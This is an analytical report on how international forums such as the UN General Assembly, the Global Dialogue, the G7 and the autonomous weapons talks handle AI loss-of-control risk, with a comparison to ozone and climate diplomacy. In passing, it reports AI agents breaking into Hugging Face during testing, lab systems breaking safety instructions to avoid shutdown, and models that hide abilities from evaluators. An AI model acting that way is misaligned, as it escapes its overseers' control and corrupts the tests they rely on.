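Aneja and Gupta question whether wider access is always a benefit. They criticise the Dialogue for treating limited access as a deficit and leaving out who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads and whether the technology helps development. A government could therefore refuse an unreliable AI system for its hospitals without giving up anything it needs. The hard cases are systems that work well but are also dangerous, such as a model that designs vaccines and could also help someone design a virus.

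## How do rules and habits limit what the forums discuss?

A small country with no AI industry can propose that the General Assembly discuss loss of control over AI, and neither the United States nor China can veto the proposal. Making progress gets harder when governments decide which body will handle the subject, what that body may produce, and whether every member has to agree.

### How a subject gets onto an agenda

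The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) set out how an item gets onto the Assembly's agenda. The Secretary-General sends members a provisional agenda at least 60 days before the regular session opens in September, and must include every item that a member proposes. A government that misses the provisional agenda can request a supplementary item up to 30 days before the opening. It attaches an explanatory memorandum and, if possible, a draft resolution. A General Committee of 28 people (the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees) then recommends whether to include the item, reject it or leave it for a later session. The five permanent members of the Security Council normally have seats on this committee but no veto. The Assembly makes the final decision, and a simple majority of those voting can delete an item.

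The Assembly can add agenda items faster in an emergency. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in several countries in February, any government could ask for an additional item "of an important and urgent character", and a simple majority could accept it. The Assembly would normally have to wait seven days and receive a committee's report before taking up the item, but two-thirds of those voting could waive both requirements.

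The Assembly can also meet in special session. The Security Council or a majority of UN members (97 of 193) can call one, and it must open within 15 days. A single government can start the process by asking the Secretary-General to poll the others, who have 30 days to agree. An emergency special session opens within 24 hours if any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, request it. That procedure dates from 1950 and covers threats to peace when a veto has stopped the Council from acting, so it would suit an AI-driven attack by one state on another better than a general warning about future systems.

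Permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto its agenda. Article 27 of the UN Charter lets any nine of the 15 members decide procedural matters and gives the permanent members a veto over everything else. The Council treats the adoption of its agenda as procedural. In December 2014, it took up human rights in North Korea although China and Russia voted against adding the topic.

The G7 and the G20 have no charter and no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the presidency for the year chooses the themes. Host countries have a similar role in the AI summits. India built its summit around developing countries, and Oweke reports early signs that Switzerland will return to safety and security in 2027.

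| Forum | Who can put a subject on the agenda? | Can one government keep it off? | What can one government block later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Any member, unless a majority objects | No | Nothing by law, although members usually look for wording that all can accept |
| Security Council | Any nine of the 15 members | No | Any decision on substance, if it is a permanent member |
| G7 and G20 | The host for the year | Yes, if it is the host | Usually, wording in the joint statement |
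| UN talks on autonomous weapons | The parties, by consensus | Yes | Any decision |

The obstacles to a General Assembly debate on loss of control are therefore political. A government has to sponsor the item, find a majority and put up with annoyance from larger countries. The legal obstacles come from the mandates of particular bodies, meaning the texts that define what each may discuss or do. The Assembly wrote many of these mandates and can change them by passing another resolution. The veto is much harder to change, because amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members.

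### The terms of the UN panel and Dialogue

The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue both work under resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution on the Scientific Panel on AI and the Dialogue limits the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". Governments tightened this limit as they negotiated. In the second draft, the phrase only described the scope of the Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the third draft explicitly restricted the resolution to the non-military domain, and that by the fourth, dated 17 July, the restriction also covered the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

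The panel can still study loss of control over a civilian model. But the same general-purpose model can serve a bank and an air force. The panel can examine whether the model follows the bank's instructions, while asking whether the air force could still stop it from choosing targets would exceed the panel's mandate. The panel would also have difficulty studying the race between the United States and China, because each government's fears include the other's military advantage.

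The Dialogue's stated purpose is to close digital divides and help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030. The resolution lists seven subjects under that purpose, and loss of control would fit at least two of them, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and "robust human oversight". A delegate may therefore raise it, but would have to explain why an AI system that copies itself abroad belongs in a meeting about development. A delegate raising broadband would not need to explain its relevance.

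The Dialogue also has very little time, as it meets once a year for up to two days. If two days provide 12 hours of speaking time, dividing it equally among the 163 delegations that came to Geneva would give each under four and a half minutes and leave none for scientists, companies or campaigners. The two co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary, so governments do not bargain over a text.

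Experts had suggested something more ambitious in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024.

| | What the experts proposed | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Two meetings a year, one more about opportunities and the other more about risks | One meeting a year, of up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Voluntary sharing at the Dialogue | Not on the list of subjects |
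| Scientific reports | An annual report, quarterly digests on development, and extra reports on new risks | One annual "non-prescriptive" report, with thematic briefs if the panel sees a need |
| Staff | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support "within existing resources" |

Governments adopted neither the meeting on risks nor the sharing of incidents, the two proposals that would have helped most with loss of control. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, recalls that when the UN discussed the matter in 2024, there was no appetite for ambitious institutions and "even less money". He was the advisory body's principal researcher, so he may be inclined to regret what governments left out.

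The resolution does provide one route to an agreed text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in May 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" before the review of the Compact. A government that wants the UN to work on loss of control could ask for it to be one of those areas. If it succeeded, the subject would be included in a text negotiated by UN members, which did not happen with the Compact or the two resolutions of 2024, though a list of priorities would not limit what anyone builds.

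### Agreed language and divided subjects

Diplomats like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted, which they call agreed language. For example, the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared in the title of the General Assembly's American-sponsored resolution of March 2024, then as the first subject listed in resolution 79/325, and as the name of a theme at the Geneva Dialogue. Reusing it spared diplomats an argument about what to call the subject. But because the phrase also covers ordinary product safety, governments can repeat it for years without deciding how much attention to give loss of control.

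A sponsor who wanted the words "loss of control" in a resolution would find no precedent for them in the Assembly's main AI texts. The best available precedent is the Bletchley Declaration, but most UN members never agreed to it and could object on those grounds.

The habit can also protect strong wording already in a text. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports that at a consultation on autonomous weapons in January 2026, some participants asked the chair to restore agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability that his draft had left out. If governments accepted a sentence on loss of control, its supporters could likewise argue in every later negotiation that it had already been agreed.

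The UN also divides AI among its bodies by subject. The advisory body named more than a dozen that could contribute to a dialogue, including the International Telecommunication Union on standards, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) on ethics, the Office for Disarmament Affairs on military systems, and the World Health Organization on health. None of them focused on the safety of frontier models. The advisory body concluded that many UN entities touch on AI governance but none deals with it comprehensively.

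The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would be hard to place in this scheme. A civilian company was testing a commercial product, so it was not a matter for disarmament, and it had little to do with development. Chesterman observes that much of the debate about everyday, military and advanced AI takes place in separate expert communities. As a result, diplomats who know how to verify an arms agreement may never attend the meetings on frontier models.

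Agencies have an interest in keeping their own part of AI work. Four UN bodies share the Dialogue's secretariat: the Secretary-General's office, the telecommunication union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United Nations (2026) scheduled the first session alongside two other meetings on digital technology, including the telecommunication union's own AI summit. For their student report *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, Goel, Nilkanth and Singh (2025) heard complaints about duplicated mandates and found that organisations had often added AI to their work without changing their structures. They conducted only three interviews, and their evidence does not show that any agency kept loss of control off an agenda.

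Adding a forum is usually easier than closing one, because each existing forum has staff, a budget and governments that like it. Bengio now leads both the international safety report and the UN's scientific panel, which review much of the same research. The G7, the OECD and the AI summits all continued after the UN created its Dialogue. A sponsor can therefore try several forums, but a foreign ministry with one official for all digital subjects cannot follow them all. Many countries also have no seat. The advisory body reviewed seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

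### Autonomous weapons: consensus and delay

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons show how these habits work over a long period. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss these weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

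Consensus gets harder as a group grows. If each government independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the sentence would be accepted 93% of the time among the G7's seven members, 28% among 128 governments and 14% among all 193 UN members. Real governments do not act independently. A small country will often stay silent rather than object alone, and the same few large countries object repeatedly. But drafters know that any phrase might meet an objection, so they have good reason to delete doubtful ones in advance.

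In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts therefore had to agree on what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. They met formally for ten days a year for three years. Their chair told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that they had adopted the elements on 4 September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes the weapons it covers, requires human judgement and control over their use, and includes measures to reduce risks and make people accountable.

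Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the result was well below his country's expectations. The group had worked on the text for three years, but a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and important paragraphs had disappeared. He still thought the elements were a solid basis for negotiating a treaty, and warned that another mandate for discussion alone would not settle the remaining disputes.

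Procedure also took up a lot of the time. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia would confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally instead. They cut the next annual meeting from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025).

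By then many governments wanted to go further. Brazil had spoken for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations, and the UN General Assembly called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

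The parties met for their review conference on 16 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day, and The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed launching negotiations. After talking through the last night, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

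The parties did not use the word "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) attributes this to a Russian refusal, while the conference president, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, mentioned only "some delegations". The change lets governments spend two years drafting a text and then disagree about whether it should be binding. The experts will make a recommendation on that question, and the parties will again need consensus to accept it.

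Accounts differ on who opposed a binding treaty. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia led the opposition and that the United States was reluctant to commit but looked for a compromise. It also lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. That is compatible with their endorsement of the 42-state statement, which supported negotiating an instrument but didn't specify that it had to be binding.

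Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible, Anews reports. Guterres had wanted governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a critic who called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions seem fair, since the parties have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but took 12 years to do so.

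The 163 states could leave the forum and use a majority in the General Assembly to start treaty talks. In 2008, governments that had tired of the same forum adopted a ban on cluster munitions elsewhere. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of a new one too.

Governments face the same choice with frontier AI, except that a limit would depend mainly on the United States and China. A consensus rule would also give a veto to governments whose participation would hardly affect whether the limit works. If governments ever open talks on loss of control, the rule they choose for adopting the agenda and mandate may matter as much as the text they start from.

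### Staff, money and information

Resolution 79/325 gave the panel and the Dialogue no new money from the UN budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $110 billion, a figure that is already out of date. The UN does not need to match that, because assessing models costs far less than building them, but it does need a few people who can tell whether a company's safety test was any good. Those people can earn much more at the company.

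Goel and colleagues found a widespread lack of AI expertise inside UN agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the diplomats who would have to negotiate agreements on AI are still largely unaware of its implications. A delegate without technical advice will find it easier to discuss school connectivity than whether a model has learned to recognise a safety test, and will tend to ask for school connectivity to be discussed.

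Companies also hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. The panel's terms allow it to consult outside experts informally, but not to demand documents or test an unreleased model. If a company discovered in March that its newest model hides its abilities from evaluators, the panel could include the finding in its July report only if the company published it or a government obtained it and passed it on. Otherwise, delegates would hold their discussions without knowing about it.

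This dependence gives governments a reason to invite company executives to their meetings, as the G7 did in Évian. The executives can answer questions that no diplomat can. They also make many of the decisions a forum would want to influence, which Chesterman lists as what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. But people with a stake in the outcome may then help decide which risks the leaders hear about. A company might describe misuse by criminals in detail, since that supports keeping its models closed, and say less about its own difficulty in controlling those models. Hosts could make this less likely by giving independent evaluators the same access to leaders.

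Chesterman also stresses that governments still have considerable power over companies, markets and infrastructure. The United States or China could require its developers to report dangerous test results and could share the results with the panel. The UN lacks this information mainly because the two governments that could obtain most of it have not chosen to provide it, and a larger UN budget would not change that.

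### What the habits protect

A reasonable defence of these rules and habits is that a government that has had to agree to a text has less excuse to ignore it. The chair of the weapons group told the preparatory meeting that every delegation had felt it was making difficult concessions, and the group eventually got Russia, the United States and China to accept a description of the weapons and a requirement of human control. A vote would have produced a stronger text, but those countries could have dismissed it as the opinion of others. The defence would be more convincing if the elements were binding, since governments can easily accept wording that creates no duty.

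Governments may likewise have had to accept a weak mandate to get a panel at all. The Assembly created it without a vote, and a panel with the power to recommend bans might have faced open opposition from the countries whose companies it studies. Nobody can test this, because governments never put the stronger version to a vote.

People also defend consensus because it can protect small states. Senegal, for example, could refuse a licensing rule for advanced models until the text accommodated its universities. But small states are a large majority at the UN and would win most votes. In November the consensus rule protected Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, from the 163 states that wanted to negotiate. Having one vote each in the Assembly and the freedom to propose any item serves small states more reliably, and they have neither right in the G7.

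Requiring consensus is easier to defend at the end of a negotiation than at the beginning. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then refused to sign. It may have feared that a treaty would make its weapons look illegitimate even if it didn't join. That would be a real disadvantage for Russia, but it is a weak reason to let one government block the others from starting negotiations.

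## Were the forums right to put other AI questions first?

Forums have little time, so neglecting catastrophic risk was a mistake only if it deserved some of the attention that other AI questions received. Governments have gone furthest on AI's effects on people's rights. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The EU's AI Act, which bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk to people, entered into force that August. As Druzin and colleagues point out, neither the treaty nor the Act directly addresses human extinction. Many researchers and campaigners would defend those priorities.

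### The case for dealing with present harms first

Present harms have victims, and investigators can find out what went wrong. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. A regulator can order a company to fix such a tool and then check whether the fix worked.

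Predictions of catastrophe are much harder to check. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe can do neither, so their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. If one adviser says 10% and another says 0.01%, the expected loss differs by a factor of 1,000, and a minister can't tell who is closer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a precise number, but it does not show that the risk is small, because low estimates are personal judgments too.

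Some critics also distrust the people who give the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the focus on misinformation, biased outputs and the erosion of privacy. According to a commentary in The Wire Science, companies give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already cause. A company could, for example, warn a parliament about superintelligence while opposing better pay for the workers who label its training data. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* that the real political question is who decides what kinds of AI people build.

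These are good reasons to look closely at what a company asks for, but a self-serving warning can still be correct. Academics and campaigners joined executives in signing the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Swoboda and colleagues also note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products.

### AI as normal technology

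Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Developers have to turn a new AI method into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

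They expect the same process to filter out dangerous systems, because an organisation would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it ran anything important. If they are right, the more important dangers are job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power, which come from people using AI for their own ends. They call runaway superintelligence a "speculative" risk and want research to test the assumptions behind it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

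Their statements from 2026 clarify the limits of the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May, they note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor also list an August essay with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

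The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that discontinuity within two to ten years. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI systems will soon improve themselves without people. METR found in autumn 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. This makes the possibility harder to dismiss, although faster progress doesn't show that AI can advance without human researchers.

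The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem for developers to solve during development, and they could say the same about escapes from tests. That may be right, but it relies on developers solving the problem before a more capable system escapes.

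Some people who worry about present harms reject the word "normal", including the education writer Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that the argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement. A government therefore can't use that argument to justify leaving AI unregulated.

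### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought such talk fuelled a race between countries and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Swoboda and colleagues set out this distraction argument step by step. Its proponents claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet, so governments neglect the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these causal claims. For example, funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.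 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge. The paper also cites President Joe Biden's executive order on AI as proof that politicians still cared about bias and fraud, but Trump has since revoked it. The paper accepts that talk of existential risk could distract somewhat from problems like bias and fraud, because the two kinds of risk sometimes call for different measures.

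Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

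In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
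| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

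A low *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they tested many hypotheses at once.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they increased it. Concern about immediate harm fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, the only real sign of distraction, but the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

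This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias, but it may not apply to diplomats. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a delegation with five minutes to speak has to leave something out. Diplomats also follow instructions, so one who cares deeply about biased software will still read out a statement about superintelligence if the ministry has sent one. Companies and campaigners may lobby the ministry for years, which is very different from reading five headlines. The sample also came from only two rich countries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

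The forums' record after 2023 offers little sign that concern about catastrophic risk distracted them from AI's present harms. After the Bletchley summit drew attention to catastrophe, governments still completed the Council of Europe treaty and adopted the General Assembly's restriction on AI that endangers human rights. A focus on growth seems to have displaced both kinds of risk. The G7's later turn to prosperity, for example, did nothing obvious for people denied jobs by biased software.

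### Do governments mean the same thing by AI?

People also argue past each other because some mean chatbots when they say "AI", while others mean superintelligence or ordinary machine learning. Sarosh Nagar argues in *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026) that this confusion is a core reason for the lack of international action. He thinks disagreement about how quickly and how far AI will change society matters even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expects AI to transform nearly everything very soon.

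Official texts don't fully support the claim about definitions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty define an AI system in almost the same words, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so governments can evidently agree on a definition. But this one covers both spam filters and frontier models, so a delegate can accept it without knowing which of them a meeting is about or how much either will change the world. Nagar's point about the scale of change therefore still holds.

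Different terms need not prevent an agreement either. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on what one called "super intelligence" and the other called "AI". GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) had argued in July that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. A shared definition would not settle their main remaining disagreement, which is over who should make the rules.

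Terms for risk are used just as loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and Bengio used terms such as "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that policy documents often use "AI" for what researchers call machine learning, which makes readers think of superhuman systems when the subject is a narrow and fallible algorithm. Two delegates could support a sentence on "serious AI risks" without agreeing on any action, because one is thinking of software that wrongly stops welfare payments and the other of an engineered pandemic.

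### Reasons not to wait

Putting present harms first assumes that governments can deal with catastrophe later. A court can compensate someone denied a job because of biased software, but it could not undo a permanent loss of control over AI.

A common reply is that people would notice the danger and intervene. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that intervening after a superintelligence exists would help much, because they think the argument underestimates what such a system could do. If they are right, the useful decisions come before then, when the evidence is still incomplete.

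Governments also need time to prepare. *Radical Optionality* argues that if transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and its capabilities are deeply uncertain, governments should build institutions that would be useful in many scenarios. This argument supports hiring evaluators and agreeing on procedures, and a government can accept it without believing that catastrophe is likely. The UN took almost two years to hold one meeting, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be late.

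The evidence has also become stronger. At Bletchley in 2023, governments had to rely largely on arguments about future systems. By 2026 the UN panel could cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. By then, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face during a test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also describes the June breach in Australia and a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. Developers have now failed to contain systems they were testing, which was mostly a prediction in 2023, though none of these cases shows that a permanent loss of control is likely.

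Giving more time to present harms was therefore reasonable in 2023 and 2024. It is much harder to justify having no negotiations on loss of control by the end of 2026, because forums can put present harms first without spending all their time on them. If the Geneva Dialogue had 12 hours for discussion, giving one to loss of control would have left 11 for everything else. Work on present harms can also reduce existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's current effects on society and politics may make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods had already destroyed trust in health authorities, an engineered pandemic would probably kill more people.

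### Measures that both sides want

Narayanan and Kapoor list many policies that they think would help however AI turns out, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. They disagree with people who fear superintelligence mainly about who should be allowed to have powerful models.

| Measure | If AI is normal technology | If AI may escape control |
|---|---|---|
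| Reporting serious incidents | Useful, because it shows which harms actually occur | Useful as an early warning |
| Independent audits, with legal protection for researchers | Useful | Useful, though a system may recognise a test |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Useful against any bioterrorist | Useful, but not enough |
| Open models | Mostly good, because they spread power and help defenders | Dangerous, because nobody can recall them |
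| Licences for building powerful models | Harmful, because they concentrate power | Possibly necessary |
| A moratorium on superintelligence | Unjustified | Necessary, according to some campaigners |

The campaign group ControlAI argued for a global moratorium in Persuasion in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such proposals. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments would need ever harsher controls to gain a short delay. They also worry that a world relying on one barrier would be badly prepared if that barrier failed. Someone who fears superintelligence could answer that a few months might be enough to fix a dangerous model, and that defences against criminals would not stop a system that can outwit its defenders.

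In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and they don't expect compromise on these measures to work. But they tell policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. Their May essay says that voluntary testing before release is a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of government. A limit that governments negotiated and parliaments ratified would at least not bypass that process, as an emergency order would.

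Even the shared measures can fail if their details are wrong. If a rule counts an incident only when someone gets hurt, a company doesn't have to report an agent that escapes but harms no one. The Institute for Law & AI warns that limitations in the EU AI Act's reporting duty could let incidents like the one at Hugging Face go unreported. Testing also needs political support. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, Fuelle and Lang hoped that governments would use the New Delhi summit to make progress on evaluations, but the governments agreed only on voluntary principles.

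Governments have been slow to act even where the two sides agree. They left sharing incident reports off the Dialogue's list of subjects, although the UN's own advisers had proposed it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. Sharing incident reports would have helped with both present harms and loss of control, so forums that were really putting present harms first would have had good reason to adopt it.

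## How did earlier dangers reach the agenda before a disaster?

Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities before the UN first met, but governments have taken up some other dangers before many people died. They eventually limited the gases that damage the ozone layer, and they made weaker or later arrangements on climate change and asteroid impacts.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from most ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured a loss. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997) says that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was already writing internal reports on ozone in 1975. Governments first discussed it in UNEP's Governing Council in 1976, according to *Vienna Convention*,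 a history on a Turkish government website. A UNEP meeting of experts then drew up a plan of action in 1977, which led to more research.

Governments began negotiating before the research had settled the question. UNEP recalls that estimates of the likely damage fluctuated widely from year to year, and that some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the diplomacy, dates the negotiating group to 1981 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs, but it committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, it also gave UNEP the power to start talks on a protocol to regulate CFCs.

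Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC production and then reduced it. Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* describes the Vienna Convention as action taken before the environmental effects were evident. That is true of the convention but not of the CFC limits, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* counts the hole among the catalysts. Still, the hole was a scientific measurement rather than a disaster visible to the public. Its discovery probably sped up the talks, but governments could respond within about two years because they had already drafted proposals and agreed where to negotiate.

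The economics also helped, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so its producers had reason to want rules that also applied to their European competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply.

### Climate change

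Progress on ozone changed what some scientists thought was possible on climate. At a conference in Villach, Austria, in October 1985, an international group of scientists concluded that the world could warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than at any time in human history, and urged governments to begin working on policy.

Franz found that the science had changed much less than the advice. Participants were struck that other greenhouse gases could bring forward the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide to about 2030, within their own or their children's lifetimes. But researchers had known about these gases for years. Thomas Malone had chaired a 1983 American report that took them into account and still recommended caution. The report described global agreement on a policy as doubtful and predicted that even modest progress on such problems would take decades. At Villach,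 Malone called for a convention and pointed to the ozone agreement as a sign that attitudes had changed. In Kingdon's terms, he already knew about the problem but now saw a feasible proposal.

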